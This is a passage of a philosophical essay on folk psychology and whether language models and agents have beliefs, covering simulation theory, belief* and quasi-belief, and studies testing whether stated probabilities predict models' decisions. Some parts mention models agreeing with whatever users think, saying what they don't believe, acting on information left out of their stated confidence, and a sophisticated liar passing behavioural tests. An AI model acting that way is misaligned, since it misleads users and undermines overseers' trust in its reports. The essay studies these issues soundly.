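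Simulation theorists answered that these observers had run their decision-making on the wrong inputs. Someone who reads two sentences about a lottery isn't holding a ticket she picked, and just being told that she chose one can't make her feel reluctant to part with it. In 1995, Anton Kühberger and colleagues also had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, and observers can hardly be faulted for failing to predict an effect that often doesn't happen.

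The answer is reasonable, but it could explain away any mistake unless we can tell in some other way which inputs an observer used. Goldman later looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. An observer who uses her own mind to predict others will sometimes forget to set aside what she knows or wants, so she should tend to expect others to be more like her than they are. People do make such mistakes. When Rothmaler and colleagues asked adults to press a button to show which box the woman in the video was reaching for, the adults' own knowledge of where the object was affected how quickly they responded. A theory-theorist can explain this too, since a theory might include the assumption that other people's beliefs are usually true.

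The disagreement has narrowed. In *Mindreading* (2003), Nichols and Stich accepted that people use their own reasoning to predict what others will infer, but still thought that other kinds of prediction depend on information about minds. Goldman also allowed for a mixture. People probably use more than one method, since the grammar and lottery ticket cases seem to favour different ones.

### What the observer has to know already

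Dennett doubted that simulation could work without a theory. He wrote that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on how much he knew about engineering. Goldman replied that only some simulations depend on a theory. An economist's computer model of a country is only as good as the theory in its program. But engineers can test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel without a theory that predicts the result, because air flows round the model much as it flows round a real aeroplane. Dennett's mind works like another person's, so he could simulate that person in the same way, even though nothing in him works like a bridge.

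Goldman's comparison answers Dennett, but it also shows that an observer still needs information about the other person. Air does not flow round a small model exactly as it flows round a full-sized aeroplane, so engineers have to know which differences in size and speed matter and how to correct for them. An observer likewise has to decide what to pretend. To predict what the man with the umbrella will do, she must have some idea of whether he expects rain and whether he minds getting wet. She can estimate whether he expects rain by imagining what she would believe if she had been looking at the same clouds. But if he has enjoyed storms since childhood, she must find that out some other way.

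Explaining an action is harder than predicting one. Decision-making runs from beliefs and desires to acts, so an observer who sees the man leave his umbrella behind has to try out possible beliefs and desires in her own decision-making until she finds a pair that would lead her to leave it too. More than one pair will, so she needs evidence about the man and some view of what people usually want to choose between them.

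Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to simulation. In their terms, an observer who simulates the lottery player assumes that his planner is the same as her own. This would rule out the anti-rational explanation, that he buys the ticket because it is what he least wants to do. It may also explain why human observers so often agree about each other's goals without having learned the same theory. But nothing in his behaviour shows that his planner is like hers, and the assumption works only because people resemble each other.

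Whether the observer has a theory of mind depends on how much the term covers. She doesn't need a list of platitudes about belief and desire, because her own dispositions to reason and choose can stand in for most of them. But she relies on those dispositions being a good guide to the other person's, and on further information where they aren't. If a theory of mind is any set of assumptions about how mental states lead to behaviour, she has one, though much of it exists only as the way her own mind works. If it must be a body of information about minds, she needs much less of it than theory-theorists supposed.

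The less an agent resembles the observer, the more of that information she needs. Some differences affect only the inputs. She can predict which tomatoes a colour-blind friend will pick by imagining that the red and green ones look alike and then choosing as usual. Other differences affect how the agent processes the inputs. Few adults who imagined being three years old would expect to say that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the new cupboard. Psychologists had to ask children to discover that three-year-olds give this answer, and an adult who wants to predict it has to set aside the answer she would give herself.

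Behaviour rules don't have this weakness, because anyone can record what an agent does without being like it. But they are reliable only in situations similar to those already observed, whereas a simulation can also make predictions about new ones. Those predictions may be less reliable than they look. A chess player can often predict a computer's next move by asking what she would play in its position, even if it chooses its moves by a completely different method, because a strong move is strong for both of them. But if the computer has a weakness that no human player shares, she can predict its moves correctly for a hundred games and still not know when it will blunder.

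## Applying folk psychology to AI systems

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Users and researchers describe the chatbots built on such models as knowing, thinking and wanting things. But a chatbot, like the chess computer, may make mistakes that no person would, so an observer needs a reason to think that assumptions about human minds apply to it.

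Consider two systems. One is a bare model that puts most of its probability on "Paris" when given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". The other is a booking agent a company built on this model. Its program runs the model repeatedly, keeps a file of notes, and uses the model's output to search for flights and pay for them. When a user writes that she would like to see the Eiffel Tower in May, the agent buys her a ticket to Paris.

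An observer who says that an AI agent believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris makes much the same assumptions as one who says that a woman believes there is beer in the fridge. Both assume that a single thing has the belief and lasts long enough to act on it, and that something plays the role of a desire. The observer of the agent also assumes that its behaviour stays consistent when users phrase their requests differently and, if they rely on what it writes, that the writing means something.

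The bare model meets few of these conditions. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as these systems become more sophisticated, though he would still add caveats for a simple chatbot.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple a quick argument for crediting even the bare model with beliefs. The argument is that the model can tell us the capital of France, so it knows what the capital is, and anyone who knows something also believes it. The paper objects partly because beliefs are supposed to be true, and a false one is defective, whereas a bare model that continues a flat-earther's speech with another falsehood may have predicted the text perfectly. When the model outputs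 "Paris", it may represent only what people tend to write about France's capital.

### The argument for attribution

The more careful argument starts from a theory of belief:

1. To believe something is to have certain dispositions, or to have a state with a certain role, or to be interpretable in a certain way.
2. Some AI systems meet one or more of these conditions.
3. If the corresponding theory is true, those systems have beliefs.

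*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this argument to language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. Its main example is a group of agents that researchers placed in a simulated town, Smallville, in 2023. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its plans. It would be hard to explain what those conversations had in common without referring to that goal.

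Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs according to almost every theory they consider. The table applies their reasoning to the booking agent and compares the agent with the bare model.

| Theory of belief | Booking agent | Bare model |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispositions to act and reason** | believes | hardly, since it has nothing to act for |
| **Dispositions that include conscious experience** | in between at best, unless it is conscious | further from believing, since it also lacks most of the other dispositions |
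| **Interpretivism** | believes, if this best explains the booking | doubtful, since predicting text explains the completion as well |
| **Lewis's functionalism** | believes, if its states fit the platitudes | doubtful, since the platitudes about desire and action have little to apply to |
| **Representationalism** | believes | may have a suitable representation, but may not use it as a belief |
| **Roles taken from the scientific study of human minds** | perhaps not, because it works so differently | perhaps not |

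The first step is easier to dispute than it appears in the table. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, under Marcus's definition, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the definition.

The representationalist verdict depends on the agent's notes. A sentence in the file has content and helps to cause what the agent does, so it meets Fodor's conditions for a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agent's language of thought is English. The argument works well for "the user wants to travel in May", which the booking agent has written down. But the agent has no note about where the Eiffel Tower is. It relies on whatever in the underlying model produces "Paris", so the argument doesn't cover that belief. A note isn't always enough for a belief either. If a note didn't affect what the model did,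 the agent would be like Andi with her stored sentence about giraffes.

### Representing and acting

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) examines a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. It takes five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The internal states should carry information about the world, help to cause the model's output, and combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The relations between these states should mirror relations between the things they represent, and the states should result from some process of selection.

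Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Some of their evidence comes from probes, which read information off a model's inner states, and some comes from behaviour. In one experiment, after researchers gave GPT-3 examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, it could match names for blues with their codes. It had never seen a colour, but it seemed to have learned how colours are related. As for selection, training keeps the changes that reduce a model's errors, somewhat as natural selection keeps useful traits. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree.

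They are less confident that models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They see no reason why a person who could act only through text would lack beliefs, even though producing text may not seem like much of an action. They also cite agents that write software, which divide a task into parts, make a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. An interpretivist can naturally describe such an agent as wanting the program to work and believing that the last change broke it.

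Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications. Users set these agents' goals, and an agent may start each session with no memory of the last one. Training may also have given it a patchwork of tendencies that don't add up to coherent desires. Having goals set by users isn't very troubling, since a courier can want to deliver a parcel to an address that somebody else chose. The memory problem doesn't apply to agents that keep notes, like those in Smallville. The lack of coherent desires is more serious, because an observer can't infer the agent's beliefs from the ticket without knowing what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is quite strong evidence for inner representations, but leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires.

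### Belief* and quasi-belief

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a blogger called Jessica describes a talk about how language models make medical decisions. Someone in the audience interrupted to object to the word "beliefs", and the speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either. Philosophers have proposed new terms that would avoid this objection.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, suggests "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk. It requires the behavioural dispositions of a believer, and cognitive ones that can be explained in terms of behaviour, but no conscious experience. Roughly, a language model believes* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it meets five conditions:

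- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so when this is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, denies what obviously follows from it, or professes ignorance.
- It commonly draws simple conclusions from it when they matter, such as that a visitor to the tower will be in France.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

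In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then a few lines later cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that it had no belief* about this, although models of that time did well enough with familiar facts about Paris. Much better models have since replaced them, so the test illustrates his definition better than it describes current systems.

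On his own theory, a system without conscious experience is at best in between believing and not believing, even if it clearly believes*. He expects most people to drop the asterisk and just say that such a system "believes". If someone secretly moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot returns to the old drawer, people will say it "thinks" the pills are still there, as they say of Maxi and his chocolate.

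Schwitzgebel's five conditions leave out desire, which causes a familiar problem. If a user asks for a story in which thieves move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model will write that the tower is in Rome. That doesn't count against the belief* that the tower is in Paris, but only because the model is telling a story and not trying to inform anyone. An observer who excuses the output is therefore assuming something about the model's goal. The definition works for ordinary questions because developers have trained chatbots to answer them truthfully, which lets the observer take the goal for granted.

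In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" something if an appropriate scheme of interpretation would treat its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating the meaning of a new word. People have quasi-beliefs too, and presumably so does Block's machine with its table of conversations. The term leaves open whether a language model really believes anything, what more that would take, and which scheme of interpretation is appropriate. Two observers who disagree about a model's goals can therefore still disagree about what it quasi-believes, just as Nina and Tom disagreed about the man who bet on rain.

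*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. The difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not seem to be just one of degree. A defender of the term could reply that it is meant to be easy to satisfy, and that quasi-desires differ in how much they explain. ELIZA's quasi-desire lets an observer predict only that it will ask another question. The booking agent's quasi-belief about the tower, together with its goal, lets the observer predict which flights it will search for, which offers it will ignore and what it will tell a user who asks about a visa.

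Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, go further than Chalmers. They call a state an "F-belief" if it has content and the causes and effects that Fodor required. They argue that such a state is mental even if human belief involves more, so a model that had one would have a real but thin kind of belief. But a sceptic can accept that models have F-beliefs and deny that these are mental, and the definition does not settle that disagreement.

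### "It only predicts the next word"

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Henry Shevlin (2026) distinguishes three broad views. On the "mindless machines" view, attributions of mental states to language models are false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, they are false but can be useful, like talk about characters in a novel. Shevlin develops a third view, that models may be "minimal cognitive agents" with states somewhat like beliefs and desires.

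People who hold the mindless machines view often argue that a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. A neuroscientist's account of a woman's walk to the fridge doesn't usually make people doubt that she wanted a beer, and critics need to explain why language models are different. A model might also have to do some reasoning to predict the next word, as when it completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

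Grzankowski and colleagues add that the mechanical explanation is nearly uninformative. "It predicts the next word" explains why the model outputs "Paris", but it would have explained "Rome" just as well. By contrast, an observer who thinks the booking agent believes the tower is in Paris expects it to choose a Paris airport.

This is a good answer to a vague mechanical explanation, but a specific one may still compete with an explanation that appeals to belief. If the model has only memorised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it would complete that sentence correctly but might fail when a user asks for a hotel near the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that shallow pattern-matching explanations lead to predictions of this kind. They also accept that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model reports having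 experiences, even if it has none.

### Instability and role-play

A small change in wording can greatly change a language model's output. Suppose the booking agent buys a ticket to Paris when the user asks to "see the Eiffel Tower", but to Las Vegas, which has a replica, when she asks to "visit" it. She might reasonably doubt that the agent has any settled belief about where the tower is. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires.

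Some mistakes are easier to excuse. Earlier models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception, because a model receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. Some models also knew an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be the injured boy's mother, and gave the same answer even when the text said that his mother had died in the crash. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

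Under Schwitzgebel's test for excuses, a model's failure to count letters is weak evidence of what it believes about strawberries, because the failure doesn't spread far beyond spelling. But buying a ticket to the wrong continent is a failure in just the kind of behaviour that the belief should explain. Chalmers thinks that models are consistent enough about enough things to have many quasi-beliefs, and that where they are inconsistent, we can say they have no quasi-beliefs on those matters.

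Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two further replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so conflicting answers would come from different agents. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. The second reply could explain why a model agrees with whatever each user thinks. But an observer who can call any answer that doesn't fit a lie can keep almost any attribution, as Tom kept his by changing what money was worth in the rain. To support this reply, the observer would need to predict when the model will say something it doesn't believe.

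On the roleplay view, even a consistent chatbot is only performing a character. Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires someone playing the role. The perfect actor, for example, has his own belief about the fridge, which differs from the one he acts out. If nothing behind the chatbot has beliefs of its own, there is no such contrast. Shevlin also thinks users will find it hard to keep treating chatbots as fiction when companies design them to seem human. The comparison with fiction also fits the booking agent badly, because the agent's actions have real effects, such as charging a user's credit card.

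### Words without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If they are right, the model's sentence about the Eiffel Tower has no definite meaning, and an observer can't treat it as expressing a belief.

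Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false, because she meant the animal. They argue that something similar holds for all words. Any string of sounds could have meant something else, and a speaker's intentions help to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so it matters which one the speaker intends to use. Similarly, "Paris" may name the French capital or a town in Texas.

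Some philosophers argue that a model can use "Paris" to mean whatever its linguistic community means by it, just as people can use "Aristotle" without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this doesn't determine which of a word's established meanings a speaker is using. Someone can repeat a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the first speaker meant, but then the meaning of their words depends on the first speaker's intentions.

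Their claim that models lack intentions is easier to question. It rests partly on the argument that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, so text does carry information about them, and some models also receive images. The claim also comes close to assuming the conclusion. If intentions, like beliefs, depend on dispositions or on interpretability, then whether models have them is part of the dispute. By contrast, Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that if interpretivism is true, a model's use of a new name to refer to something is evidence that it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

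An observer can also attribute beliefs to a system without relying on what its words mean, as Lewis proposed to do with Karl. The ticket an agent buys shows which Paris it has picked out. If it consistently buys tickets to Paris, France, for people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, this is evidence about what it believes.

### Expectations that fail elsewhere

Saying that a model believes something may mislead people even if it is true. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. A person who knows that a certain woman wrote a certain book can usually say who wrote the book. But Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study of models that learned facts of the form "A is B" and failed to infer "B is A". An observer who relied on the word "knows" would have wrongly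 predicted that the models could make this inference. Adding "quasi-" would not have helped, because the observer also needed to know which inferences the models could make.

Defenders can point out that people already speak of what dogs and chimpanzees want without expecting them to be like humans. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions instead of asking whether a system has it or not. A system might then be very good at drawing conclusions from a fact but poor at remembering it. This seems a sensible way to describe the booking agent, but it makes the word "believes" less informative by itself, because the observer has to find out separately which of the usual consequences follow.

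### Which entity has the belief?

When people say that "the model" believes something, the belief might belong to any of several things. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers considers the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, and a thread, which is held together by the memory of one conversation. Another candidate is the character that the model may be playing.

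The hardware is a poor candidate for what people talk to, because one machine may serve many users at once, and different machines may produce successive replies to the same user. Chalmers concludes that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory. An online shopping basket likewise remains the same basket even if the shop's computers move it from one machine to another.

The answer matters for the objection about instability. If one user persuades a chatbot that her flight leaves at noon and another persuades it that his leaves at six, the two conversations are different believers, so neither has contradictory beliefs. But the observer shouldn't treat conversations as unrelated, because the same model produces the answers in all of them. She can be confident that the chatbot will also say in a new conversation that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Similarly, two employees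 have separate beliefs about their jobs, but those beliefs agree because both employees learned from the same handbook.

Now suppose the company replaces the model but keeps the agent's notes. The agent will still act on the user's wish to travel in May, but its answer about the tower will come from the new model. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that a character can't be psychologically continuous if several distinct models take turns producing it. One reply is that the character exists in the exchange between model and user, and was never part of any model. To predict the booking, it may be enough to know where each piece of information is stored and how long it will last.

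A character can also believe things that the conversation as a whole does not support. If a user asks the chatbot to speak as a Parisian of 1880, the character will not know about the Eiffel Tower, which was built later. But if the user then asks for a ticket to see the tower, the agent may still book a flight to Paris. An observer should therefore consider the agent's beliefs when predicting the booking and the Parisian's beliefs when predicting the next line of dialogue.

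### What the word "believes" carries over

An observer who says that the booking agent believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris must keep several parts of folk psychology. The belief must have a content, such as being about Paris rather than Rome, and differ from a supposition made for the sake of a story. It must combine with other beliefs and respond to evidence. It must also work with a goal, because an agent that wanted to keep its user away from the tower would use the same belief to send her somewhere else. The observer must also say which entity has the belief. These requirements remain even if the observer says "believes*" or "quasi-believes".

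Other parts can be dropped. The agent needn't have a body, have seen the tower, or make the mistakes people make. On most theories, it needn't be conscious either, although Schwitzgebel would then count it as only partly a believer. Some psychologists and philosophers think that the discomfort people often feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs is part of what belief is. Anyone who agrees may have to deny that the agent believes anything, but can still predict where it will send the user. The agent doesn't need lasting memory either, since people have beliefs they soon forget. But an observer who expects it to avoid early flights next time should check whether it wrote down that the user hates them.

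## Testing whether attributed beliefs predict what language models do

If the booking agent buys a ticket to Paris because it believes the Eiffel Tower is there, an observer should also be able to predict which city it will name when asked about hotels near the tower. A few correct predictions would prove little, because the observer can explain away each failure by attributing different goals to the agent. Researchers have recently designed stricter tests that make the observer say beforehand how a belief leads to behaviour.

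In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a language model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They inferred the number from some of the answers, without looking inside the model, and used it to predict the others.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

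In one of their cases, a language model reads the profile of a 70-year-old man with no reported diabetes or high blood pressure and answers sixteen questions that depend on whether he has chronic kidney disease. The model gets each question in a separate prompt, with instructions to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Kind of question | How many | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability as a number** | 1 | How probable is it that he has the disease? |
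| **Five-step scale** | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| **Plain decision** | 1 | Should he be screened? |
| **Decision with a threshold** | 4 | Screen him if the probability is at least 10 per cent |
| **Decision with costs** | 4 | Missing the disease is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| **Bet** | 4 | Win nine points if he has the disease, lose one if he doesn't |

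The thresholds, costs and bets frame the same problem in three ways. A bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking, on average, if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is 10 per cent for nine points. The other versions used 2, 4 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20 and 5 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the cases were patients from a national health survey in the United States. In the second, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read descriptions of social-science experiments and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

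### From a belief to an answer

Let *z* be the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, between 0 and 1. The formulas use its log-odds, logit(*z*) = ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)], which is 0 when *z* is 0.5 and increases as *z* does. For each yes-or-no question *j*, the assumed link is:

> logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The belief varies from patient to patient, but αⱼ and βⱼ stay the same. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", which is where logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. The size of βⱼ determines how sharply it switches. When the question asks for a probability, the link is:

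> stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This is a distribution of numbers between 0 and 1 whose average is *z*. The larger φ is, the closer the stated probabilities stay to the belief.

Suppose a model is 0.15 confident that the patient is ill, and switches at exactly the right point for each bet. It should take the bet that wins nine points and decline the one that wins four. The formula gives these chances of accepting:

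| | Win nine points (switches at 10%) | Win four points (switches at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp switch (β = 4)** | 86% | 20% |
| **Gradual switch (β = 1)** | 61% | 41% |

An observer who knew the belief could predict the first model's bets quite well, but would often be wrong about the second.

### Why the links have to be restricted

Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number can encode arbitrary behaviour if the rules linking the number to the behaviour are flexible enough. For example, an observer could record the thirteen yes-or-no answers among the sixteen as digits after a decimal point, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", as in 0.1011001110100. The rule "answer yes to the fifth question if the fifth digit after the point is 1" then gives the right answer, and similar rules give the other twelve, even if the answers make no sense.

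Predicting answers that the observer hasn't seen is a harder test, but passing it doesn't by itself show that the predictions depend on attributing beliefs to the model. Suppose a model recommends screening only for patients it has called healthy. An observer could predict its decisions perfectly from its stated probabilities, but not by assuming that it believes those probabilities and wants to find the disease. In a blog post, Wilder argues that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

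The test therefore tells us something about belief only because the links are restricted in advance:

- The number must account for everything the sixteen answers have in common. Once the observer knows it, one answer gives no further help in predicting another. This is a form of *sufficiency*.
- A higher degree of belief must always make "yes" more likely. This is *monotonicity*.
- Stated probabilities must equal the degree of belief on average.

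These restrictions are the observer's theory of mind. They resemble some of Lewis's platitudes, for example that people generally say what they think, and that the more confident people are that someone is ill, the more willing they are to test that person. Monotonicity also includes an assumption about desire, since greater confidence that someone is ill favours screening only if the screener would rather screen the sick than the healthy. It excludes the perverse model from the start, much as assuming rationality excluded the anti-rational lottery player.

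The decisions alone could not replace the assumption about stated probabilities. Suppose another observer thinks that the model's confidence is always higher than the probability it states, and adds the same amount *c* to logit(*z*) for every patient. If this observer also subtracts βⱼ*c* from each αⱼ, the predicted decisions stay the same. On this theory, the model understates its confidence but also needs more confidence to act than its instructions require, and the two faults cancel. The decisions cannot rule this theory out, just as the man's bets on rain could not settle whether Nina or Tom was right.

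Smolin and Wilder took sufficiency and monotonicity from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder co-wrote. That paper considers agents that pursue a goal roughly rationally, even if they sometimes choose at random. The observer doesn't need to know the goal, but the value of an action must depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the patient's profile. Without this limit, the agent might simply want to do whatever it does, like the fully rational lottery player.

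Yamin and colleagues proved that, with the limit in place, an observer who has only stated probabilities, choices and true outcomes from a single kind of decision can test nothing beyond sufficiency and monotonicity. If an agent meets both conditions, such data cannot distinguish it from a roughly rational agent that really has the beliefs it reports. A sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass. Behaviour can therefore refute even this minimal theory of mind, but behaviour that agrees with it doesn't prove that the agent has the reported beliefs.

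### What the hidden number predicted

Smolin and Wilder estimated the links separately for each model and domain, then tested them on the one-fifth of cases they had set aside. For each of these cases, they inferred the belief from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict those answers.

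For highly capable models, these predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much harder to predict, and the predictions generally improved with a model's overall capability.

A harder test asked whether the observer could predict answers to a type of question that had played no part in estimating the links. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate links with a shared one, in which τⱼ is the threshold that the instructions imply:

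> logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

They estimated α and β from two framings, for example the thresholds and the costs, and used the estimates to predict the third, the bets. They then did the same across domains, predicting the third from the other two, and also tested changing the framing and the domain together. For the best models, the predictions still ranked nearly all pairs correctly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate. An observer of a strong model can therefore use estimates from Werewolf to predict how the model will act on its beliefs about kidney patients.

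The strongest models also came closest to switching decisions at the threshold in their instructions. Weaker ones often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. In people, this might just be caution about risk. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, since their answers in each framing vary with the same hidden number, but that they don't consistently convert these beliefs into probabilities and thresholds. That description seems reasonable for models whose answers the number predicts fairly well, but it is less clear what an observer gains by attributing beliefs to the least predictable ones.

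They then tested whether the theory was too simple by relaxing it in two ways. One version let each link bend at several points instead of following a straight line in log-odds. The other added a second hidden number, which could make a "yes" more or less likely depending on the question. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, the predictions were about as good as before. If the models' decisions had also depended on a separate attitude that varied from case to case, the second number should have improved the predictions.

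These checks support the simple theory but don't show that it is the only one that works. The bent links still had to be monotone, so the comparison included no theory without that assumption. All sixteen questions were about the same unknown fact, and twelve of them stated a threshold, costs or payoffs. That left less for a second number to explain than in ordinary life, where an observer has to work out what an agent wants as well as what it believes.

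An observer could also link the answers directly to one another without attributing a belief, but that would take 16 × 15 = 240 rules instead of sixteen links. The shared formula can also handle a new threshold without a new rule. But as with Whiten's intermediate state, these advantages don't show that the state is mental, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

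### When statements and actions disagree

Earlier experiments had suggested that models' stated confidence poorly predicts what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were about future events. They then showed the models the odds from a forecasting site and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time.

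Most of the models could do the task when the event was the toss of a fair coin, so they weren't simply unable to calculate a bet. Seeing the odds might have changed their estimates, but a model that moved its estimate part of the way towards the market's would normally have bet less, not switched sides. When Pal and colleagues changed how each model should value money, its bets also agreed closely with one another, but they didn't match its stated confidence. An observer would therefore attribute different beliefs to a model depending on whether they relied on its bets or its statements.

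Two other experiments gave milder results. In one, models could look up the answer to a trivia question. They generally did so more often when their confidence was low, but the connection was weak and for some models almost absent. In the other, a user told models that their answers were wrong, and the models were somewhat more likely to defend the answers they were confident in. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, but being well calibrated hardly predicted whether a model would act on its confidence.

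The newer models that Smolin and Wilder tested were more consistent. For the best of them, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success that all the other available answers gave together. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from the method. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best one given the model's stated confidence, whereas the separate links allow for a model whose confidence threshold for betting is consistently a little high. The shared link allows for this much less, but the strongest models did well on that too.

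Yamin and colleagues found smaller discrepancies in four medical tasks. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Their version of sufficiency requires that, once the stated probability is known, the decision doesn't help predict whether the patient has the condition. Suppose a man says every morning that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, but takes his umbrella mainly on days when it does rain. His umbrella predicts rain better than his forecast does, so the forecast can't express all the information he is acting on.

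In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability left out. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting that condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. The models did better on monotonicity, the requirement that choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly met this requirement, and only Llama's choices about children with fever clearly violated it.

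One explanation is that the models have relevant information that they leave out of their stated beliefs. Another is that a model reaches slightly different conclusions in the two conversations. Its decision would then add information, as a second opinion does, even if the model reported its belief accurately each time.

Separating beliefs from actions is harder when the observer also has to infer a model's goals. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small maze drawn in text, where it needed a key to open a door. They used the model's internal activity to estimate its beliefs about its position, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The gap is the estimated value the model loses by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs. The average gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27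 afterwards, although the estimated beliefs had become less precise.

But the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the observer's mistaken theory of the model's values. The evidence was more direct in three cases, where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it.

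People's descriptions of themselves don't always match their conduct either, as Schwitzgebel's examples showed. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in models, which rated themselves as 77.5 per cent altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6 per cent of the time. This is a reason to doubt models' general accounts of their character, but it does not show that they misreport their beliefs about a particular patient.

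### Probabilities that don't add up

A person who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for one worth £1 if it stays dry, loses 10p whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One exists whenever someone's stated probabilities break the basic laws of probability. Here the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1.

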